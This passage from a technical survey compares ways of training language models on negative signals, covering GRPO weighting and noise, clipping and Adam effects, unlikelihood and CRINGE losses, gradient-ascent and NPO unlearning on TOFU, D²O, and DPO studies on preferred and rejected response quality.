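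Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model that had not gone through SFT, solved about 2.5% of arithmetic puzzles before being trained on them. Training with GRPO raised this to about 74%, while Linear-R and two similar weightings raised it to about 80%. The choice of weighting made no notable difference for two other models that SFT had already made competent.

More weight on hard prompts cannot be the whole explanation. A fourth method also stopped at about 74%, even though it gave every prompt an effective weight of 1, slightly more than the 0.9 that Linear-R gives prompts with a solve rate of 0.1. Linear-R gives easy prompts less weight than this method does. Linear-R also gives every answer an advantage of −1 when the whole group is wrong, whereas GRPO makes no update in that case.

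Studies disagree about those all-wrong groups. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, attribute GRPO's main advantage to discarding them, with reward normalisation contributing less. The equality may explain why they can do harm. When $p$ is close to zero, small parameter changes hardly affect it, so the penalties almost cancel on average, but any small sample of wrong answers still changes the model. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this by scaling each prompt's penalties by the share of answers that the check did not mark wrong. This removes all-wrong groups and gives more weight to prompts the model often solves, the opposite of Linear-R's weighting. The method had the best average pass@16 of the reinforcement learning methods tested on two models.

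### Small groups of samples

The two signals are equal when averaged over infinitely many samples, but a trainer typically draws only 8 or 16 answers per prompt. With $p=0.25$ and eight answers, about one group in ten contains no successes, and success-only training skips it. The most common group has two successes and six failures, so the two methods learn from different text.

Success-only and failure-only training also differ in noise. If right and wrong answers move the parameters equally strongly, the mean squared size of one answer's update is proportional to $p$ for success-only training, $q$ for failure-only training and $pq$ with the solve rate as the baseline. At $p=0.25$, these factors are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.19. The average update is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from noise. Failure-only training is therefore noisier than success-only training on hard prompts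 and less noisy on easy ones.

Wrong answers tend to move the parameters more than right ones. Decugis and colleagues note that wrong answers are often longer and, in their runs, contained less likely tokens, which makes their scores larger. If reducing noise were the only aim, the best baseline would then be below $p$, which means lighter penalties for wrong answers. Decugis and colleagues calculate that the difference matters little unless one kind of answer has about twice the squared score of the other.

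Much of the noise falls on words unrelated to correctness, such as the formatting and stock phrases that right and wrong answers share. Success-only training reinforces whichever of these the sampled successes contain, and the effect averages out only over many samples. Penalties on the same tokens in wrong answers cancel it within the group. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) found that, compared with success-only training, adding penalties for wrong answers moved the updates from template and formatting tokens to reasoning tokens.

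### Random drift on solved prompts

Noise that averages to zero can still accumulate. Suppose a model always solves a prompt, uses two correct methods equally often, and is sampled eight times. The solve rate can't rise, so the average update is zero. But success-only training still reinforces all eight answers, and 73% of the time they don't split evenly between the methods. The update then reinforces one method more than the other, and nothing afterwards restores the balance. Failure-only training makes no update here because there are no failures to penalise, and Zhu and colleagues list this among its strengths. It drifts instead on prompts the model never solves, where it keeps penalising whichever mistakes the model happens to make.

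*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this sampling noise to genetic drift in a small population. It finds that the typical size of the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per group, so quadrupling the group halves the noise.

Theorists disagree about whether anything besides chance causes one correct answer to replace another. In the model of GRPO in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, the ratio between two correct answers stays the same on average, and only sampling noise changes it. In the same model, STaR, which fine-tunes on a model's own correct answers, turns any early lead into complete dominance. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that GRPO amplifies leads too. The two analyses assume different update steps. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that the probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same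 percentage, while an ordinary gradient step on the logits raises the likelier answer's logit more. Trainers use ordinary gradients, although parameters shared between prompts complicate both analyses.

This loss of variety is hard to reverse and can spread to other questions. In the simulations in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, a correct answer that became too rare to appear in the samples received almost no signal and did not recover. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when training narrowed a model's answers to questions it had solved, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied.

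### Dividing by the number of answers kept

Some training code averages over the answers it keeps instead of all the answers it samples, which changes how much weight each prompt gets. Averaging over successes gives $\nabla_S=\nabla_\theta p/p$, which raises $\log p$, as Davis and Recht show for methods that keep only correct answers. Averaging over failures gives $-\nabla_F=\nabla_\theta p/q$, which raises $-\log(1-p)$. With unlimited samples, a prompt with a 10% solve rate has a weight of 10 in the success-only version and 1.1 in the failure-only version, and these weights swap at a 90% solve rate.

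Small groups reduce the contrast because a group with no answers to keep produces no update. With eight answers per group, the weight of 10 falls to 5.7. Using a single divisor for the whole batch avoids the problem because it changes only the step size.

The losses that Zhu and colleagues print for their training runs average over the $T$ tokens of each answer. Dividing by $T$ makes the two updates differ by $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[1/T]$. This gives success-only training an extra push towards short answers, because a short success gets more reward per token and a short failure gets more penalty per token.

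### Clipping and repeated steps

Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts and then updated the model in mini-batches of 256, so most updates used answers from a slightly older model. Multiplying each answer's score by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled would restore the equality. In practice, trainers use a clipped ratio for each token instead, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* describes the per-token ratio as a biased approximation.

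Clipping stops reinforcing a token once its ratio rises above an upper limit, and stops penalizing it once the ratio falls below a lower one. Zhu and colleagues, who set these limits at 1.2 and 0.8, argue that clipping restricts the size of an update and preserves its direction. That is true of a single token, but a sum over tokens changes direction when some of its terms drop out. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) calculates that the missing terms are roughly those that would push the model further in the direction it has already moved.

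Clipping can make the two signals diverge when a model keeps training on the same samples. Suppose a prompt has one-token answers and the solve rate starts at $p=0.25$. Success-only training stops when the right answer's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, or 0.30. Failure-only training stops when the wrong answers, falling in proportion, reach 0.8 times their old total of 0.75, or 0.60, which raises the solve rate to 0.40. If the solve rate starts at 0.75, success-only training can raise it to 0.90 and failure-only training to 0.80. The same clipping therefore favours penalties on hard prompts and rewards on easy ones. It has no effect on the first step with fresh answers, when every ratio of new to old probability is 1, so the size of the gap depends on how far the model moves before the trainer samples again.

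### How Adam moves unsampled tokens

Adam breaks the equality even if the trainer takes only one step per batch. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so a parameter whose gradients are always tiny can move as far as one whose gradients are large. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that a result about the average gradient therefore does not carry over directly to the parameters.

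Decugis and colleagues work out how this affects the tokens that a batch never contains, which are most of the vocabulary. The softmax gradient gives an unsampled token's logit a total push proportional to the token's probability times the sum of the advantages in the batch, with the sign reversed. For a group of $G$ answers, that sum averages $G(m_S-m_F)$. With eight answers and $p=0.25$, this average is +2 for success-only training, −6 for failure-only training and 0 for Dr. GRPO.

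With plain gradient steps, the push has no net effect in the long run. For example, a token might have a one-in-a-million probability and no bearing on correctness. Under failure-only training, each time the model writes a different token in a wrong answer, the rare token's logit rises by about a millionth. About once in every million tokens in wrong answers, the model writes the rare token, and the penalty lowers its logit by about 1, which cancels the million small rises. An optimiser that kept only the sign of each gradient would make each rise as large as the single fall, so the token's logit would climb.

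Adam comes close to such an optimiser for rarely sampled tokens. Failure-heavy training then raises all unsampled tokens by a similar amount, whatever the prompt, which flattens the model's predictions and increases entropy. Success-heavy training pushes those tokens down and reduces entropy. Zhu and colleagues' weighted method is failure-heavy on prompts the model solves less than 91% of the time, while ordinary rewards of +1 and −1 are failure-heavy below 50%.

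Decugis and colleagues looked for this uniform movement in their trained models. In sign-biased runs, the main component of the change to the output layer had the same sign for more than 99.9% of the vocabulary. This pattern fits the theory but does not by itself show whether the tokens rose or fell, though entropy moved in the predicted direction.

The proof covers only the sign-keeping optimiser and a single output layer. It also assumes that the probabilities of unsampled tokens are unrelated to the context, and it does not predict how much entropy will change. In practice, Adam adds a small constant to its divisor, so tokens with tiny gradients may hardly move. The effect was weaker in larger models. The output layer accounted for about 97% of the total weight change in a failure-heavy run with 7 billion parameters, but only about 4% in one with 32 billion. The larger model's run also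 used a much milder bias ($\delta=0.8$ instead of 0.3), so size may not explain all of the difference.

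## Experiments that train only on text to avoid

Training on a fixed collection of bad text keeps penalising the same sentences, no matter how unlikely they have become. In such experiments, the model usually remains usable only if the loss limits the penalty or something else keeps good outputs likely.

### Unlikelihood training

The early work dates from 2019, when people often complained that language models repeated themselves. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

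Their remedy, unlikelihood training, penalises a token $c$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\log(1-p_c)$$

Reversing the SFT loss would give $\log p_c$ instead. Both losses fall as the token becomes less likely, but the reversed SFT loss pushes the token's logit down with a force of $1-p_c$, and unlikelihood with a force of $p_c$. In the earlier four-token example, A has a probability of 0.60 and D of 0.01, so the reversed loss pushes A down by 0.40 and D by 0.99, while unlikelihood pushes A down by 0.60 and D by 0.01. Unlikelihood therefore concentrates on errors the model is likely to make and causes almost no squeezing when the token is already rare. Its loss also cannot fall below zero.

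Welleck and colleagues applied the penalty in two ways. In the token-level version, the model reads a real article, and at each position the loss reinforces the correct next word and penalises every other word that has already occurred. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a 100-word continuation and the loss penalises words in repeated phrases. This second stage lasted only 1,500 updates, about half of which were ordinary training on articles.

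| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive updates only | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| With token-level penalties | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| With sequence-level penalties | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| With both | 5.8% | 26.7 |

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, barely changed. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons. Training to predict articles continued throughout, so the experiment shows what the penalties add to training on good text, but not what they would do alone.

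Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the method to dialogue to reduce copying, repetition, overused words and contradictions. The work on contradictions is closest to later alignment training because its negative examples were a fixed set of about 110,000 contradictory sentence pairs. Crowdworkers had annotated the facts stated in individual sentences, and the dataset's creators used these annotations to infer which pairs conflicted. Before training, the model rated contradictions as more likely than neutral remarks, with perplexities of 12.5 and 36.7. Afterwards the figures were 248.9 and 39.4, and perplexity on ordinary conversation had risen only from 11.4 to 11.9. The trained model had also seen some 300,000 consistent pairs that the baseline had not, so the penalty may not account for all of the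 improvement.

### Supplying a substitute token

Unlikelihood leaves open which token should take the place of the penalised one. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, let the model choose. For each token $x^-$ in a bad response, they sample a substitute $x^+$ from the model's own most likely predictions, leaving out the bad token, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}}=\log\left(1+e^{\,s(x^-)-s(x^+)}\right)$$

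where $s$ is the logit. The gradient lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount, and touches no others. This is the cancellation that DPO achieves only while its two responses share the same preceding text. The push also fades as the bad token becomes unlikely compared with its substitute. As in unlikelihood training, ordinary positive updates on good responses continue alongside.

Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter chatbot to answer toxic remarks safely. A classifier judged 59.4% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after CRINGE. They then had the model write new replies, labelled these with the classifier and trained it again, which raised the figure to 99.9%. Using the same classifier for labelling and scoring inflates that last result, though the method also scored better on a different safety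 tool. Word overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.6.

The quality of the substitute depends on the model that supplies it. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model "already sufficiently good" to offer reasonable candidates, and they did not study what happens with a poor one.

### Why gradient ascent wrecks a model

Machine unlearning is a harder test because the training data can consist entirely of text to avoid. The aim is to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain documents, such as private or copyrighted ones, without retraining it from scratch. The obvious method is gradient ascent, which uses the SFT loss with its sign reversed.

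Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested the method on TOFU, a dataset of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the resulting model with one never trained on the authors to be forgotten. A score near 1 means the test finds no difference, and Zhang and colleagues count anything below 0.05 as failure. Model utility measures performance on everything the model should still know.

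With gradient ascent, forget quality rose briefly and then fell, while utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step when the target was 1% of the authors, and never reached 0.05 when the target was 5% or 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradient ascent pushing just as hard on an example after the model has forgotten it. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports the same outcome. The loss on text the model should keep exploded within tens of steps and utility fell to 0.000, so the study left plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods.

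A collapsed model can score perfectly on some measures of forgetting. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained this way about the professions of an invented author's parents, and it answered by repeating the word "always". The answer scored 0.00, the best possible score for forgetting, on both the probability of the original text and overlap with it.

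### A penalty that fades

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO with the preferred response deleted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

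At the start, the two models give the response the same probability, so $W$ is 1. With $\beta=0.1$, $W$ drops to 0.24 once the response's log-probability has fallen by 20, and to 0.013 once it has fallen by 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stops shrinking and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

The loss reaches its floor of zero only when the response's probability is zero, so the penalty never quite stops, but it lowers the probability more and more slowly. If the gradient of the log-probability keeps a constant size, each further fall of 1 in log-probability eventually takes about 10% more steps than the one before. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) nevertheless counts NPO among the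 methods whose optimisation runs out of control and damages the model.

On TOFU, only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 mark when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. At 10%, the only method that passed and largely preserved utility was NPO combined with positive updates on retained text, which is data the model should not forget. Retained text improved forgetting as well as utility. Forget quality rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the coefficient on retained text from 0 to 2, then declined at higher values. They suggest that retained text preserves the form of an answer while the penalty removes the facts, so the model responds like one that was never trained on that author. With coefficients of 5 and 12, the combination could make the model forget 50% and 90% of the authors while keeping utility above 0.55.

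### Revisions of NPO

NPO weights each response by how far its probability has fallen from its starting value. Suppose one response begins with a log-probability of −1 and another with −30. After each has fallen by 20, NPO gives them the same weight, although the first is still far more likely. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this reference model bias and reports that NPO was less effective at making models forget strongly memorised answers. It was also less effective on the shorter half of the answers (forget quality 0.58) than on the longer half (0.81). A second problem is that the weight $W$ starts near 1 for every response, so the first epoch resembles gradient ascent and reduces utility early.

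Simply deleting the reference model from $W$ leaves a constant, which is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead make the penalty depend on the response's average probability per token. Writing $g$ for the geometric mean of its token probabilities and $|y|$ for its length, the weight in their method, SimNPO, is

$$w=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2g^\beta}{1+g^\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, the second factor is 0.95 when $g$ is 0.9 and 0.18 when $g$ is 0.1. The table gives results for forgetting 5% of TOFU, where the original model has a utility of 0.62. Gradient difference is gradient ascent plus positive updates on retained text.

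| Method | Fading penalty | Retained text | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | 0.000000002 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | No | Yes | 0.000000004 | 0.56 |
| NPO | Yes | Yes | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Training on retained text preserved the model's utility, and the fading penalty made forgetting more effective. Not all of SimNPO's advantage comes from this fading, since dividing by length improved on gradient difference even with $\beta$ set to zero, which removes the fading.

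Li and colleagues reached the opposite ranking of NPO and SimNPO. Their score combined several measures of memorisation with utility. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 10% of the authors to be forgotten, NPO scored 0.63 and SimNPO 0.29, against 0.65 for a retrained model. SimNPO preserved slightly more utility but left far more of the target data memorised. The two studies used different models and measured forgetting differently, so neither ranking is safe to generalise.

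Li and colleagues' main complaint is that a model trained with NPO can still give the unwanted answer in different words. When asked which language an invented author writes in, the original model generated the answer that she "typically writes her books in English", and the NPO model generated "She mainly writes in English." They attribute this to the squeezing effect. They tracked the log-probabilities of the original model's most likely answers, which tend to be paraphrases of the target, and found that both gradient ascent and NPO raised them at first. Since a memorised answer is the model's most likely output, penalising it should indeed benefit the next most likely answers most.

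They therefore also penalise the model's other likely outputs. One version spreads each token's penalty over the model's top predictions, and the other samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the text to forget. On the 8B model, the second version scored barely above NPO when forgetting 10% of the authors, at 0.64, but scored 0.60 against NPO's 0.53 when forgetting 5%. Both results include retained text.

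Newer methods drop the reversed loss. *BLADE* (2026) trains the model towards uncertainty on the text to forget. Its gradient becomes zero once the entropy passes a threshold, so the penalty stops completely, whereas NPO's only fades. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) replaces ascent with ordinary descent on a loss that cannot go below zero. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports that memorisation-based methods of this kind are about as effective as ascent at forgetting, without its instability. It also cites evidence that ascent changes a model's outputs but leaves much of its internal representation of the knowledge intact.

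### Alignment from harmful examples

Unlearning succeeds if the model no longer knows something, but an assistant trained to avoid harmful answers must still give useful ones. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can learn to do both without human-approved examples. They asked this because many responses that annotators preferred in public safety datasets were themselves toxic, and often hardly less harmful than the rejected ones.

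Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D²O), keeps the rejected responses and replaces the preferred one with $K$ responses written by the model in training. In the notation used for DPO, with the original model as reference, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{O}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta(y_i)-\alpha\,\Delta(y_l)\right)$$

Averaging over several responses dilutes the effect of any harmful ones. Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts with $K=11$. Two reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, with ties not counted as wins.

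| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| Rejected responses only, NPO-like loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO, self-generated responses as preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

D²O reduced harmfulness most. DPO trained on the full dataset did worse, scoring −3.16, despite using over 20 times as many human labels. But D²O also lowered helpfulness by 1.31 points, a loss that Duan and colleagues call non-negligible. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 38.6. Ordinary DPO with the same self-generated responses reduced harmfulness less but lost almost no helpfulness.

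The NPO-like row comes from a test in which Duan and colleagues removed the self-generated responses. Training on rejected responses alone did about as well as DPO on human-labelled pairs. The preferred responses in this dataset therefore added almost nothing, which fits the claim that they were poor. The gradient ascent result is harder to interpret. Its scores are close to the original model's, which suggests that training hardly changed the model, but Duan and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic unlearning.

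Duan and colleagues gave the model instructions, including moral ones, when sampling its self-generated responses, so these responses also carried more guidance than the phrase "only negative samples" suggests. Without those instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09, a worse result than using no positive responses. Alpaca's unprompted answers were probably too harmful to be worth reinforcing. On another model, Phi-3-mini, adding high-quality responses that GPT-4o had helped select barely changed harmfulness, from −15.13 to −15.35, but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78.

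### Whether any method works without an anchor

Every method that worked for long had at least one anchor, meaning something that limits the penalty or holds good outputs in place.

| Method | What limits the penalty | What keeps good outputs likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gradient difference | Nothing | Retained text |
| Unlikelihood | Fades with the token's probability | Human-written text |
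| CRINGE | Fades as the substitute overtakes the bad token | Good responses and substitute tokens |
| NPO | Fades as the response falls below its starting probability | Nothing, or retained text |
| SimNPO | Fades with the average token probability | Retained text |
| D²O | Fades as the margin over the rejected response grows | Self-generated responses |

Of the methods that worked, plain NPO has the least support, with no positive examples and only a fading penalty measured against the starting model. On TOFU, it forgot 1% of the authors almost perfectly while keeping reasonable utility, and the similar loss in Duan and colleagues' test made Alpaca less harmful. Positive examples are therefore not always necessary, but each result either had a drawback or came from a small task. Zhang and colleagues found that retained text mattered more as the share to forget grew, and according to *Fast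 Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), practical methods typically include it.

Positive examples without a fading penalty give a less stable result. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* explains that retained text can balance the constant push of gradient ascent, so that training settles. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the model stayed usable but failed the forgetting test. Gradient difference did better on Li and colleagues' combined score, which does not require a match with a retrained model, than on Fan's test, though it still scored 0.50 against NPO's 0.63.

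Without either kind of anchor, gradient ascent worked only when training stopped early. In the 1% task, some baselines without NPO's fading penalty reached meaningful forgetting before they collapsed. But the best stopping point varied between tasks with no pattern that Zhang and colleagues could find, and no stopping point was good enough when the model had to forget a larger share of the authors.

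## Experiments on the quality of preferred and rejected responses

In unlearning, retained text keeps the model usable while the penalty makes it forget other text. The preferred response has the same role in a preference pair, and researchers disagree about how good it needs to be. Pan and colleagues found its quality decisive, while Geng and colleagues found that a difference in quality between the two responses can be enough. Both groups trained the same starting model with DPO.

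The starting model was Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI had put through SFT but not yet through preference training.

### Five tiers of responses

Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each prompt, scored them with a large reward model, and ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. On 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, the mean scores from best to worst were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54. Only the differences between these scores are meaningful, since the scale has no natural zero.

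They then varied one response in each pair at a time. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference model's answer, with a correction to remove the advantage of longer answers. The other four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods). The gaps and the last column of the table are calculated from the published scores.

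| Preferred / rejected tier | Gap in mean score | AlpacaEval | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low / worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium / worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High / worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best / worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best / low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best / medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best / high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |

Raising the quality of the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval. Changing the quality of the rejected response moved the score by only 2.9 points, between 33.6 and 36.5. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the same two changes moved the score by 5.7 and 1.7 points.

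Their explanation starts from the policy that would minimise the DPO loss if data were unlimited. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution from which the preferred responses come and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones, and suppose that the two are drawn independently. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

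Suppose one dataset rejects poor answers and another rejects terrible ones, and neither kind appears among the preferred responses. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is then close to zero for both kinds, and the ratio for good answers may be similar in the two datasets, so they can lead to similar policies. This argument requires the preferred and rejected distributions to differ, because if $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing.

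A second theorem covers a version of DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the model writes new rejected ones as it trains. When $\beta$ is small, DPO's multiplier stays near one half. The rejected side of the update is then roughly proportional to the average score of the model's own answers, and that average is zero, as in the derivation for reinforcement learning above. What remains is

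$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. In other words, this kind of DPO is approximately SFT on the preferred responses with a weak pull towards the starting point.

The experimental results were consistent with this. With the best tier as training data, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval and DPO with fresh rejected responses scored 37.6. With Open Assistant 2 as the dataset, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0. DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons across both datasets and five benchmarks, but by less than a point in eight of those nine.

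Rejected responses do add something in ordinary DPO. With the same preferred responses and stored rejected ones from the worst tier, DPO averaged 71.2 on the four benchmarks other than AlpacaEval, compared with 68.1 for SFT. On AlpacaEval, the two were less than a point apart.

### Holding the gap still

In the tier experiment, improving the preferred response while the rejected one stayed the same also widened the quality gap between them, so either change could have produced the gain. Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two effects.

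| What changed | Preferred score | Gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better preferred response, large gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 (+8.7) |
| Better preferred response, small gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 (+7.1) |
| Wider gap, same preferred response | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 (+1.4) |
| Wider gap, same preferred response | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 (+0.8) |

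Keeping the reward gap between the two responses constant meant that the rejected response had to improve along with the preferred one. The model therefore did better when training penalised better answers, as long as the answers it reinforced improved too. Each extra point of reward score for the preferred response corresponded to a gain of 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for each extra point in the gap.

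In another comparison, a gain of 3.0 to 4.6 points is attributed to a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses, but the preferred responses also differ in mean score, by 0.58 and 1.44. The last two rows of the table are therefore a cleaner test of the gap's effect.

### Weak answers preferred to weaker ones

Geng and colleagues built their preference pairs without a judge. For each of about 265,000 prompts, they used a response from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct as the preferred one and a response from the 1.5B version as the rejected one, assuming that the larger model would usually do better. GPT-4o agreed with that ranking in 80.5% of cases. They compared their dataset with the Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models had written the responses and GPT-4o had picked the winners. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave the preferred responses a mean score of 4.44 in the Tülu 3 data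 and 3.98 in theirs.

| Preference data | Preferred model's own average | Trained model's average, 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The lead of 0.4 over the Tülu 3 data means little because almost all of it comes from AlpacaEval. On the other ten benchmarks, the two models tie at 66.1, which is still remarkable given how much stronger the Tülu 3 data was.

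However, Qwen 3B beats the starting model on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 and the starting model 31.2. About 85% of the total gain came on those seven benchmarks, and some of that could be ordinary imitation. Imitation cannot explain the result on IFEval, where training raised the model's score from 71.3 to 78.6, although Qwen 3B scores only 64.0. It also cannot easily explain the result on AlpacaEval, where the trained model scored 36.1, about twice Qwen 3B's 17.8.

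In a separate test, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, leaving only responses from weaker models. SFT on the remaining preferred responses lowered Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5.

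One experiment isolated the effect using a countable quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer when asked to include some.

| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
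| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Both answers in the successful pair had fewer sections than the model normally produced, so the increase must have come from the preferred answer having more sections than the rejected one. But the trained model put nearly every word in bold, because the pairs had trained it to add more formatting without setting a limit.

To find out how large a quality gap between preferred and rejected responses a model needs, Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations and trained on responses from each pair. Performance rose with the gap in GPT-4o's ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The absolute quality of the preferred response mattered until it roughly matched the level of the model being trained, and made little difference beyond that. Training on the 1.5B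 model's responses as preferred and the 0.5B model's as rejected helped less than the gap would predict, probably because the preferred responses were much weaker than the starting model's own.

Two combinations made the model worse, those that paired a preferred response from the 72B model with a rejected one from the 32B or 14B model. In these pairs, both responses were far better than anything the starting model could write, and the probabilities of both fell during training, a case of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

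### Where the disagreement comes from

The widening gap explains little of the difference in scores in the tier experiment. Low-over-worst and best-over-low pairs have nearly the same gap, 3.6 and 4.0, but training on them gives AlpacaEval scores of 25.8 and 34.5. Best-over-high pairs have less than half the gap of high-over-worst pairs, yet training on them gives a score 2.7 points higher. The matched-gap tests support the same conclusion. These results also fit the plateau that Geng and colleagues found, if most of the pairs were already past it. The two teams measured gaps on different scales, so one cannot check where the plateau would fall among the tiers.

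The choice of benchmark explains more of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues judged their comparisons mainly by AlpacaEval, which was one of 11 benchmarks for Geng and colleagues. AlpacaEval is also unusually sensitive to training data. Its scores ranged from 15.8 to 36.1 across the three weak datasets in the second study, while the average of the other ten benchmarks ranged only from 63.6 to 66.1. Without AlpacaEval, raising the preferred response from low to best in the UltraFeedback tier experiment adds 2.9 points, and changing the rejected response makes a difference of up to 2.2, so the quality of the preferred response does not clearly dominate.

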